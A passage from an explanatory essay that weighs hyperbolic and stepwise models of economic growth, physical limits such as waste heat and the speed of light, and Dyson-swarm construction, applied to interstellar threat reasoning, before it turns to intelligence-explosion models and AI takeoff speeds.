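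The fit failed because Malthus's half of the model stopped working. Women had almost five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s. Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation that new technology raised the value of education, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. More people still produced more ideas, and ideas still produced more output, but the extra output no longer produced more people. Von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted the curve to a period when extra output did lead to more people, and they could not have predicted the change from population figures up to 1960.

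### Output instead of people

Output kept growing quickly after population growth slowed, so the hyperbola might still describe the economy. Roodman tested this with a model that allows for luck:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is world output. The first term in the bracket is the hyperbolic growth that von Foerster used, and δ is a steady rate of gain or loss, such as knowledge being forgotten. The last term adds random shocks of size σ, where dW is a step of a continuous random walk. A plague or a lucky invention therefore affects all later output, as in real history.

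When the model is fitted to output since 10,000 BCE, its estimate of B is 0.55, which means that each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. Starting from the 2019 economy, the model gives a median date of 2047, give or take 16 years, for output becoming infinite, and a probability of about one in 10^69 that this never happens. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* gives a less dramatic version of the result, a 50% chance that the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

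Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. He argues that a model that predicts infinite output has left out something that must eventually matter, such as the time ideas take to spread, the ways people respond to change, or the energy and natural resources that production uses up. When he simulated an economy whose growth depletes its resources, it took off and then collapsed. He thinks growth that speeds up as the economy gets larger is unstable and could lead to a boom, a crash, or some mixture of the two.

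He also checked the model against history by fitting it only to data before a given date and asking how surprising the next figure was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated paths, but since 1990 the figures have been surprisingly low. With data only up to 2000, the same method puts the median date at which output reaches infinity at 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moves it to 2047, so the date is receding nearly as fast as time passes. This suggests that growth has fallen below the model's curve, at least for now.

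### Steps instead of a curve

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled economic growth differently, as a series of separate modes, each growing at a constant rate until a much faster one took over. He fitted the model to world product over two million years in two ways. One adds exponential curves together, and the other, which he prefers, lets neighbouring modes replace or reinforce each other. The table shows both estimates of each mode's doubling time, and how long a thousandfold rise would take.

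| Mode | Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold rise | Distance at which near-light weapons take that long to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000–230,000 years | about 2.2 million years | 1.1 million light-years |
| Farming | 860–909 years | about 9,000 years | 4,500 light-years |
| Industry | 6.3–15 years | 63–150 years | 30–75 light-years |

The distance for the hunting mode is about ten times the width of the galaxy, so no watcher in the Milky Way would ever need to strike early against a people who stayed in that mode.

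The danger is a shift to a new growth mode. Each mode was more than a hundred times faster than the one before, and if the next shift is equally large, the economy would double every one to three weeks and grow a thousandfold in less than eight months. That would surprise an observer at any interstellar distance and satisfy the strongest version of Liu's premise. But Hanson extrapolates from only three earlier shifts, one of them from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations, and he presents the result as what follows if the pattern continues.

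Hanson's curves fit the past much better than a simple hyperbola, with an average error under 2% compared with 10%, partly because they have more adjustable parameters. His best hyperbola reached infinity in 2004. In his preferred version of the curves, growth with a six-year doubling time becomes dominant around 2020, but the world economy is growing far more slowly than that.

### How good are the ancient figures?

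Both models rely on estimates for periods when almost no one collected data. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE and concluded that they come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. Growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but the evidence fits a one-time transition at least as well.

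A modest error in the population estimates could erase the acceleration before 1500. On Roodman's figures, population grew 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and 0.064% a year from then to 1500. If the true population in 1 CE was one and a half times the estimate, those rates become 0.041% and 0.037%, so growth slowed. Roodman tested how such errors would affect his forecast by raising or lowering the oldest figures almost threefold and later ones by less. The date when the forecast reaches infinity moved only to 2043 or 2050, because the surge since 1500 affects it much more than earlier growth does.

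That surge is the best argument for the other side. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted in his reply to Garfinkel that the figures for 1 to 1500 are close to useless. But the data are better after 1500, and growth has sped up continuously since then, which three constant rates describe badly. A model with three rates also has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better than a hyperbola even if it is wrong. Roodman added, in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that Garfinkel had mostly argued against B = 1, whereas any B above zero leads to infinity. Still, he thought it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes and that all of them are over.

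Garfinkel favours a messier alternative than Hanson's, in which growth in each era was irregular but something limited how fast it could go. Garfinkel's doubts are well founded for the period before 1500. Christiano's argument is stronger for the period after 1500, but those five centuries contain only one industrial revolution, so we cannot tell from them whether the pattern is a general law or the result of a single event.

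The two readings differ mainly in how much warning they give an observer. If growth depends on size, as in the hyperbola, an explosion is nearly certain, but an observer who can measure a civilization's size can predict roughly when it will take off, possibly thousands of years ahead. If takeoff is a rare event that needs the right conditions, it is uncertain, and a society may look unchanged for millennia and then industrialize in two centuries. The second case is worse for an observer worried about an explosion, because it is hard to foresee.

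### Growth now

The smooth version of Roodman's curve has a growth rate of 1/(B(t_c − t)), which is nearly 9% for 2026. Actual growth is about a third of that or less. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which compares economic scenarios for AI, takes 2.07% a year as the historical trend and assumes it lasts through 2026. Estimates that weight countries by purchasing power, such as the International Monetary Fund's, are about 3%.

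Energy use is growing more slowly still. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) finds that world energy production from 1966 to 2024 followed a straight line, rising by about 2.5 × 10^11 watts each year, with a few years of decline. That yearly increase was about 5% of the total in the 1960s and is about 1.3% now, below the average of 2.4% since the 1950s. If growth stayed at 2.4%, energy production would match the Sun's output in about 1,300 years. On the straight line it would take 1.6 × 10^15 years, far longer than the Sun will last, and even a thousandfold rise would take some 76,000 years. A 58-year trend is too short to extrapolate that far, but the difference between these estimates shows how much the growth-rate table depends on assuming that growth compounds.

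Living standards in the richest countries have grown steadily, with income per person in the United States rising about 1.7% a year since 1820. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, connects this steady growth with the acceleration that came before it. For most of the last ten thousand years, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Once richer parents began having fewer children, this loop broke and growth became steady. Growth could accelerate again if more output could again produce more researchers, which is why he and Roodman both single out AI.

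### Japan after 1853

Luo Ji argues that contact alone can set off an explosion. The closest thing to a test on Earth is Japan, which for more than two centuries had limited its trade with Europeans to a Dutch post at Nagasaki. In 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. Fifteen years later, reformers overthrew the shogun's government and restored the Meiji emperor. They hired foreign engineers, sent students and ministers abroad, and opened the first railway in 1872. In 1905, 52 years after Perry arrived, Japan destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima. A watcher 26 light-years away would need about the same 52 years to see Perry arrive and strike Earth with a weapon travelling near the speed of light.

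Japan's economy grew at an ordinary pace, so this is weaker evidence for Luo Ji than it looks. By Angus Maddison's estimates, which Roodman also uses, output grew about 2.4% a year from 1870 to 1913 and did not quite triple. Japan became dangerous much faster than it became rich because it could buy weapons. All four battleships in its line at Tsushima were built in British shipyards. Japan's fastest growth came later, at more than 9% a year from 1950 to 1973, and slowed as the country caught up with the leading economies.

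Catching up is faster than inventing because somebody else has already found out what works. A simple model of it is

growth rate of follower = g + β·ln(F/A)

where F is the technology of the leader, A is that of the follower, g is the leader's growth rate, and β measures how quickly the follower learns. The further behind the follower is, the faster it grows. As A approaches F, the logarithm goes to zero and the follower slows to the leader's pace. Copying alone never carries it past the leader. Luo Ji's weaker civilization overtakes the stronger one, and for that it would have to start inventing faster than the leader did.

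A civilization may become a lethal threat well before it reaches technological parity, though. Japan did not have to surpass Britain to sink Russian ships. The risk from contact therefore depends on what the watcher reveals. A message that teaches physics could help a target on another planet a great deal, but the target would have to build every tool itself, whereas Japan could order ships from British shipyards and hire foreign engineers.

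Japan's history is also evidence against Luo Ji's stronger suggestion that merely knowing another civilization exists may be enough. The Japanese had known about Europe for three centuries, and knew that Britain had defeated China in 1842, but had not industrialized. They did so after they faced a direct threat, had a government able to respond to it, and gained access to foreign machines. China faced a similar threat earlier and made no comparable leap in the same decades. Japan in 1853 was a populous state with many literate people and a busy commercial economy, so we can infer little from it about what contact would do to foragers.

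### One history

Our own takeoff tells us almost nothing about how common takeoffs are, because every civilization that can ask the question has had one. If only one in a billion civilizations ever industrialized, the scholars of that one would look back on an accelerating history like ours, just as they would if every civilization industrialized. Roodman encountered this problem when he fitted his model to a million years of data. Starting from the tiny population of a million years ago, the model gave a 97.8% chance that no explosion would ever happen. He suggests that the model may be badly incomplete, or that humans may have been very lucky, since only lucky populations go on to study their own history.

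When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and Africa, so technology developed partly separately in each region. Kremer compared the regions around 1500, before Europeans reconnected them. Eurasia and Africa, the largest region, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in that order. This supports his idea that larger populations invent faster, but there are only a few cases, and the regions also differed in land, crops and climate.

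Farming arose independently in several parts of the world, so a human society with enough time and suitable plants seems fairly likely to take it up. Industry arose once and spread too quickly for anyone else to develop it separately. In the interview *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, Morris, a historian, describes this as thousands of local experiments merging into one global experiment. Some earlier societies developed surprisingly far and then stopped. At Sungir, near Moscow, foragers buried their dead around 32,000 BCE in clothes sewn with thousands of beads, as if they had hereditary chiefs, and that way of life later disappeared. People in the Americas were separated from the Old World for more than ten thousand years and built cities but did not industrialize. All of these were human societies on one planet, and another species might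 do better or worse.

Roodman's simulated histories are the best evidence on whether Liu's premise holds for civilizations "however primitive." He ran his model twenty times from the world of 10,000 BCE, which had four million people. One run exploded by 3000 BCE, seven thousand years later, and others had still not exploded by 5000 CE, so chance alone moved the takeoff date by at least eight thousand years. An observer could not predict the date, but even in the fastest run, any observer within about 3,500 light-years whose weapons travel near light speed would have had time to wait. So the literal version of Liu's premise, in which hunter-gatherers are an urgent danger, fails for most of the distances in the last section's table.

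The technological explosion premise fits farming societies better. A watcher 150 light-years away who sees fields and towns cannot tell whether it is seeing China in the year 1000, which would not industrialize for many centuries, or Britain in 1700. If it is Britain, steam engines, nuclear weapons and spacecraft will exist before any response can arrive.

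## What could slow or cap the growth?

Growth that continues for centuries runs into physical limits, and on a planet the first is probably heat. Nearly all the energy a society uses ends up as heat, whether it comes from coal, uranium or nuclear fusion. So far this heat is small, about 0.04 watts per square metre averaged over the Earth's surface, compared with about 2.7 trapped by the greenhouse gases people have added to the air.

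### Waste heat

Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam, in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated how long a planet could stay habitable if its energy use kept growing. A planet that gains extra heat warms until it radiates as much as it takes in, and its radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre and has an average temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C), so the warming is

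ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

where Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre. Rapid warming of about 6 °C might be enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide. Warming of 12 °C would make large areas too hot for people and most other mammals. At 42 °C, the planet would start to lose its water. The table applies the formula to humanity's present energy use.

| Growth in energy use | Years to 6 °C (500 times present use) | Years to 12 °C (1,050 times) | Years to 42 °C (4,300 times) |
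|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 630 | 700 | 840 |
| 2% a year | 315 | 350 | 420 |
| 3% a year | 210 | 235 | 285 |

Balbi and Lingam count from 1800, when humanity used about a thirtieth as much energy as it does now, and conclude that growth of around 1% a year makes a planet uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years. Kopparapu, Kofman and colleagues (2024), in *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature*, put the start of serious direct heating at 2338 if energy use grows 2% a year.

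Greater efficiency would delay the problem of waste heat only briefly. If a society cut its waste heat tenfold, growth of 2% a year would bring it back to the old level in 116 years. Solar power adds less heat, because most of the sunlight a panel catches would have warmed the ground anyway. The extra heat comes only from light the planet would otherwise have reflected, at most about 30% of the power collected. But covering the whole Earth with perfect panels would yield only about 8,400 times humanity's present energy use, and would warm the planet by 27 °C.

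The limit applies to heat released where people live. Power stations and factories in space, or on a lifeless planet, can shed their heat over a much larger area without warming inhabited places, so a civilization that moves its industry there can keep growing.

The limit that waste heat puts on growth does little to protect a watcher, though. The society in the earlier example that could launch a 150-tonne projectile uses about twelve times humanity's present power, which would warm the Earth by about 0.15 °C. The one that could launch a thousand tonnes with 1% of its supply uses nearly 800 times present power, which would warm it by about 9 °C. So a planet-bound society can become lethal long before it overheats its planet, but it cannot match a civilization that harnesses a star's energy.

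The speed of light also limits growth. Vinding (2017), in *The future of growth*, reports a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy that if power use grew 2.3% a year, humanity would be using as much power as all the stars in the galaxy give off within 2,500 years. That is impossible because the galaxy is 100,000 light-years across, so most of its stars could not be reached in that time. A civilization that already uses all of its own star's light can grow only by reaching other stars. The volume it can reach in t years increases at most with t³, which is a growth rate of 3/t. After 300 years of expansion at the speed of light, that is 1% a year, and after 3,000 years it is 0.1%.

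### Growth that stops early

A civilization may stop growing long before physics forces it to. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) points out that the paradox assumes civilizations expand exponentially, as humans recently have. The paper argues that exponential growth eventually uses resources faster than they can be replaced, so a civilization must then slow down or collapse. The galaxy could therefore hold many civilizations that never spread far enough for anyone to notice.

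Haqq-Misra and Baum draw their evidence from human societies. They cite the !Kung San of the Kalahari as an intelligent people who did not expand exponentially, and Easter Island as a place where people ruined their resources and their numbers crashed. Geneticists have since found evidence against the Easter Island crash. Haqq-Misra and Baum also cite the slowdown in world population growth, which has continued.

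A large and comfortable population does not need vast amounts of energy. Kopparapu and colleagues use an estimate that human well-being stops improving at about 75 gigajoules per person per year. Ten billion people at that level would need 750 exajoules a year, which solar panels on 3% of the Earth's land could supply. Thirty billion would need 2,250 exajoules, or panels on 8.9% of the land. The larger figure is less than four times what humanity uses now and about one two-thousandth of what a Type I civilization would use.

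*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) compares ten scenarios for humanity a thousand years from now. In nine of them, energy use ranges from one-twentieth to about thirty times today's level, even though several of those societies operate across most of the solar system. Only the tenth passes Type I. The scenarios are imagined and were chosen for being self-consistent, so they show that slow growth is possible but not that it is likely.

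The main objection to the argument that civilizations will stop growing is that it has to hold for all of them. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) accepts that any long-lived civilization must stabilize its population, but finds no mechanism that would stop every civilization from sending out colony ships. Similarly, if 99 civilizations in 100 stop growing, a civilization that fears its neighbors still has to worry about the other one, though any given neighbor is much less likely to have a technological explosion.

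The sustainability argument also concerns growth over the millions of years it takes to fill a galaxy, while a target may need only a century or two to become dangerous. A civilization that grows recklessly for three hundred years could destroy a neighbour before it collapses. Even the modest society of thirty billion could launch the 150-tonne projectile if it devoted a tenth of its energy to the project for about thirty years.

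### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) makes the best-known case for very fast growth. It estimates that a civilization could use Mercury as raw material to build a Dyson swarm around the Sun in 31 years. A Dyson swarm is a cloud of collectors that captures most of a star's light.

One scenario for building solar collectors from Mercury's material assumes that machines do all the work and can build more machines. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet. A tenth of the energy collected goes to throwing material off Mercury, which takes about nine megajoules per kilogram. Half of that material becomes new collectors, and each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit. The new collectors then send power back to Mercury to lift more material.

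At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre of collectors delivers about three gigawatts after losses. In five years, a tenth of that power can lift enough material for about 670 more square kilometres. The table repeats this step as a simplified version of the calculation.

| Years | Collector area (km²) | Power (watts) | Multiple of humanity's present power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 × 10^9 | 0.00015 |
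| 5 | 670 | 2 × 10^12 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 450,000 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 70 |
| 15 | 3 × 10^8 | 9 × 10^17 | 45,000 |
| 20 | 2 × 10^11 | 6 × 10^20 | 30 million |
| 25 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^23 | 20 billion |
| 30 | 4.2 × 10^16 (complete) | 1.3 × 10^26 | 6 trillion |

Armstrong and Sandberg note that most of the planet disappears in the last four years. About six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to launch probes to every galaxy humanity could ever reach.

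If a target could really do this, almost no watcher could respond in time. The target would have enough power for the 150-tonne projectile within ten years and for the thousand-tonne one within fifteen. A watcher whose weapons travel at nearly the speed of light would have to be within five to eight light-years to respond in time after seeing the work begin.

Heat is one weak point in the calculation. Over the last four years, Mercury would have to receive about 10^23 watts. If nine-tenths of that turned into heat on the planet, its surface would have to reach about 13,000 kelvin to radiate it away, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. The builders would have to work more slowly or use less material. A swarm of very thin film, which Armstrong and Sandberg think is the most likely design, might need only a thousandth of Mercury's mass. The problem also arises late. For the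 first ten to fifteen years, while the target is becoming dangerous, the extra heat is no greater than the sunlight that already falls on Mercury.

The other weak point, which matters more for the premise, is that the calculation assumes there are always enough machines to do the mining and building. It limits growth only by energy and the five-year delay. A 670-fold rise in five years means doubling about every six months, while the world economy now takes about 18 years to double. If the factories have to build copies of themselves and double only every five years, the target needs about 80 years to get the power for the smaller projectile, 110 for the larger one, and 280 to finish the swarm. Watchers within about 40 to 55 light-years could then respond in time.

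Armstrong and Sandberg treat self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence as things humans could plausibly have "over the next few millennia", but they do not say when anyone could begin. Their result therefore describes what happens after a civilization has fully automated its industry, and a distant observer would probably struggle to tell how close a civilization was to that point.

### A ceiling on technology

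Technology may have a limit. Vinding cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that no one-kilogram computer can perform more than about 10^51 operations a second. Computers that doubled in performance every two years would reach that limit in about 250 years. Vinding also cites Hanson's estimate that ten thousand years of economic growth at the present rate would multiply output by 10^200, although the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Fast growth must therefore be a short phase for any long-lasting civilization.

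There is much less agreement about how high the ceiling is. In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, the astrophysicist Robin Corbet suggests that it is fairly low. He proposes that other civilizations may be well ahead of us but have made no further leap comparable to electricity and are far from using the energy of a whole star. As signs that progress is already slowing, he cites a finding that papers and patents have become less disruptive, along with the flattening growth of the fastest supercomputers. People did almost all of the research behind these signs, so they are weak evidence about a civilization whose machines do the research. *Why haven't we found intelligent alien civilizations?* reports a more social version of the idea from a researcher named Gelis-Filho, who doubts that any civilization can keep building and running the scientific projects that new knowledge requires.

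The effect of a technological ceiling on the premise depends on whether it lies above or below the lethal threshold, the level needed to destroy another civilization across interstellar space. If the ceiling is below the threshold, no watcher has reason to fear a leap. If it is above, a watcher that has reached the ceiling cannot be overtaken, but a young target can still catch up and become dangerous before it does. Luo Ji's claim that the weaker civilization may become the stronger one would then be false for that watcher, but the claim that it may become lethal would still be true.

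Some authors think that civilizations quickly reach the limits of technology. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) assumes that a million years of development is enough. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) assumes that a civilization masters all of physics in a short burst, so every expanding species already has the best possible technology. A civilization with a billion-year head start would then have more territory but no better weapons.

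Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, argues instead that there is no ceiling, so even a very advanced civilization can never feel safe. His better argument is that no civilization could be certain its physics was complete. That is true, but the doubt shrinks with time. If a watcher has done research for a million years and found nothing new for most of that time, a newcomer presumably has only a small chance of finding, within three hundred years, something the watcher missed. Some chance remains because a species with a different history might think of things the watcher never tried. Lane compares the Polynesian outrigger with the Viking longship, two good answers to the same problem.

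### Who would fear whom?

Most civilizations, if there are any, are probably much older than ours. *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe* finds that the average Earth-like planet orbiting a Sun-like star is 1.8 ± 0.9 billion years older than Earth, and that about 74% are older. *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI* argues that any civilization we met would probably be even further ahead of us than average, because the oldest ones would dominate.

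*Contact Inequality* (Kipping, Frank and Scharf, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion without using the ages of planets. A civilization that lasts ten times as long is ten times as likely to exist when someone looks, so long-lived civilizations are overrepresented among those detected. Under the paper's model, a civilization that we detect is probably older than ours if the average lifetime could be more than about 2.7 times our current age. Counting our age from the first radio transmissions, that threshold is about 350 years.

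Humanity would therefore probably be the weaker party in a first contact. It would have reason to fear what the other side could already do, even without a technological explosion. Liu's premise applies to the older party, which has to consider that the younger one might suddenly overtake it, but the older party may be hard to frighten. In a million years it could have settled many stars, which would make it harder to destroy, and placed probes near every planet that might produce a rival.

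The premise applies best to two young civilizations, each confined to one planet. Smith (2021), in *Communicating extraterrestrial intelligence (CETI) interaction models based on the Drake Equation*, estimates the average gap in technological age as L/N, where L is how long civilizations last and N is how many exist at once. If a thousand civilizations each last a million years, the gap is a thousand years. But L/N is the average time between one civilization's appearance and the next anywhere in the galaxy, and two neighbours are more like a random pair. If civilizations arise at a steady rate and all last a million years, a random pair differs in age by about 333,000 years on average, and only about one pair in 1,700 differs by less than three hundred years.

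Civilizations with shorter lifetimes are closer in age. If they last only a thousand years, about half of all pairs are within three hundred years of each other. But a watcher more than 500 light-years away would then be gone before its response arrived. Based on the spacing Korhonen calculated, the galaxy would need nearly 100,000 civilizations at once for them to have neighbours within that distance. Roughly a hundred would have to arise every year, but the galaxy forms only a few new stars a year. Pairs of young civilizations close enough to threaten each other should therefore be rare.

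*An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence* proposes that gamma-ray bursts, extremely powerful stellar explosions, used to wipe out advanced life across the galaxy so often that intelligence had no time to evolve. As the bursts became rarer, civilizations could arise in many places at around the same time. But the bursts in that model are about 200 million years apart, so civilizations that all appeared within 1% of that interval would still be spread over two million years.

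Each long-lived civilization goes through its period of fast growth once, and a watcher that waits long enough will see its neighbours do it. A watcher 100 light-years from Earth is now receiving signals that humans sent in the 1920s, and cannot know what we have built since.

### A watcher that grows

The civilization that is watching may be growing too. The essay *exponential solitude* describes two civilizations a million years apart, both advancing exponentially, and concludes that the gap between them keeps widening. If both grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant, so the younger never catches up.

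The required growth rate changes accordingly. Suppose the watcher's defences improve, or its population spreads out, so that the lethal threshold rises at a rate h. A target that starts at capability C0, when the threshold is C*, must then grow at

g = h + ln(C*/C0) / R

to be lethal when the watcher's response arrives after R years. With a thousandfold gap and h at 2% a year, the required rate at 10 light-years rises from 35% to 37%, which hardly matters. At 100 light-years it rises from 3.5% to 5.5%. At 1,000 light-years it rises from 0.35% to 2.35%, almost seven times as high. With a static watcher, the required rate falls towards zero as distance increases, but with a growing one it never falls below h. Slow growth over thousands of years, which makes distant targets look so dangerous, is then no longer enough.

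Only some kinds of growth raise the threshold. A watcher that multiplies its energy use but stays on one planet is no harder to kill, unless it uses the energy for defence. Settling other stars does more to make it harder to kill, but slowly, since each new colony is years or centuries of travel away. A watcher at the technological ceiling can no longer improve its defences by inventing new technology, so h depends only on how fast it spreads. Very old watchers may have stopped spreading too, in which case h is zero and their safety depends on what they have already built.

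## How does the intelligence-explosion argument work?

Nearly all the growth described so far came from human research, and the number of researchers rises slowly because people take decades to raise and train. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good considered what would happen if machines did the research instead. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design one better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

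As Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the argument assumes that the process repeats, with each machine designing a better one. Repetition alone does not produce an explosion. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, an endless series of them would add only twice as much as the first did. The time each step takes matters too. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a favourable case, in which computers double in speed every two years and then take over the work of making computers faster. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and after four years their speed becomes infinite. This assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of work as the last, which has not been true of computer chips.

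Recent versions of the argument focus on software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods behind AI systems. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI research while the number of computer chips stayed the same. Developers can use better software almost immediately, whereas better chips need new factories.

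The workforce would also be very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens (pieces of words) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day. At that rate, the computers could do the work of about twenty million researchers, with an uncertainty range of two million to two hundred million. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

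### The growth model

A workforce that large would speed research up, but the speed-up might be temporary. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists usually study this with a model that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = k·A^φ·R^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, R is research effort and k is a constant. A doubles when the same computers can run twice as many AI systems of the same ability, or when some other improvement is equally useful for research.

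The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the speed, because they get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is 1, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, the team's percentage gains shrink as the software gets better, because the easy ideas have already been used.

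Suppose that φ is below 1 and people do the research. To keep A growing at a steady rate g, research effort has to grow at some rate n. The growth rate of A is k·A^(φ−1)·R^λ, which stays constant only if (1 − φ)g = λn. So

g/n = λ/(1 − φ) = r

This ratio r, called the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Researchers can estimate it from history by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew.

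Now let AI do the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, so R is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = K·A^(φ+λ)

where K is another constant. The growth rate is now K·A^(φ+λ−1). If φ + λ is below 1, growth slows as the software improves and is slower than exponential. If φ + λ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ + λ is above 1, growth speeds up and becomes hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a finite date. For φ below 1, these cases are the same as r below 1, r equal to 1 and r above 1.

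Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted this equation to world population, with B = φ + λ − 1. Population stopped following it when parents grew richer and chose to have fewer children. The growth of software doesn't depend on such a choice, since a developer with a better program can run more copies of it.

### Counting the doublings

Each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1−φ−λ) times as long as the one before, or 2^(1/r − 1) times as long if λ is 1. For illustration, Eth and Davidson use a first doubling that lasts one month.

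| Doubling | Length at r = 0.7 (months) | Total time so far | Length at r = 1.3 (months) | Total time so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 1.35 | 2.3 | 0.85 | 1.9 |
| 3rd | 1.81 | 4.2 | 0.73 | 2.6 |
| 5th | 3.3 | 9.9 | 0.53 | 3.7 |
| 10th | 14.5 | 53 | 0.24 | 5.4 |
| 20th | 283 | 1,097 | 0.05 | 6.5 |

In this model, the first doubling of software quality takes a month. At exactly r = 1, every later doubling also takes a month. At r = 0.7, each doubling requires 2.7 times as much research as the last but there are only twice as many researchers, so it takes 35% longer. At r = 1.3, each doubling requires only 1.7 times as much research, so it takes 15% less time. Twenty doublings, which multiply software quality by about a million, take 91 years at r = 0.7 and six and a half months at r = 1.3. At r = 1.3, the model gives infinite quality shortly before the end of the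 seventh month.

The value of r matters less in the first year. At r = 0.7, software improves about 46-fold in that year, but only fourfold in the next. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate that AI was already improving 64-fold a year, counting better chips and higher spending as well as software. So even when r is below 1, which they call a fizzle, AI could progress for a year as fast as it does today, starting from systems that already match human researchers.

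The table assumes λ is 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, think about 0.3 is realistic, because researchers duplicate each other's work and because research also needs computers. With that figure and r = 1.3, each doubling is only 5% shorter than the last, and the date when progress becomes infinite moves from about seven months to 21 months. So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and λ strongly affects how quickly.

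No one expects software quality to become infinite, and Ord gives a reason why it couldn't even if intelligence had no ceiling. AI improves in rounds, in which a system designs its successor, the developer trains it, and the successor starts work. Reaching infinity by a finite date would take infinitely many rounds, so their length, which Ord calls the generation time, would have to shrink towards zero. Ord thinks this is very unlikely. Growth could still be faster than exponential while the rounds were getting shorter. Once they could get no shorter, Ord thinks it plausible that AI would improve by a roughly constant proportion per round, which is a very fast exponential, and then level off as it neared some limit.

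Ord also points out that the model describes growth in the amount of AI labour, which is not quite what Good meant, since twenty million competent researchers are not an ultraintelligent machine. He treats the model as something like a lower bound because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### Fast, moderate and slow takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of how quickly this might happen in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets out Bostrom's formula:

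rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. In the growth model above, R^λ is the optimization power and 1/(k·A^φ) is the recalcitrance.

Bostrom expected optimization power to rise steeply once an AI system contributed more to its own improvement than its human developers did. He also gave several reasons why recalcitrance might stay low around that time. For example, a system that has learned to read well could quickly absorb a large library. In one version of his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

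Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long AI would take to get from about human level to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff much more likely than a slow one. The speed affects how people could respond. Decades would be enough time to create new laws and institutions, but in a few hours or days people could use only the plans and safeguards they already had.

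Paul Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" defines a slow takeoff differently, as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would involve far faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

A smooth hyperbola meets Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff as long as B is below 2. With Roodman's estimate of 0.55, about five and a half years would pass between the end of the first four-year doubling and the start of the first one-year doubling. A fast takeoff by that definition would therefore need a sharper break. For example, the economy might grow 3% or 4% one year and double the next.

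### Would there be warning?

Christiano proposed the definition partly because of a long disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both think AI could become far more capable than people, but they disagree about what the world would look like just before that happened.

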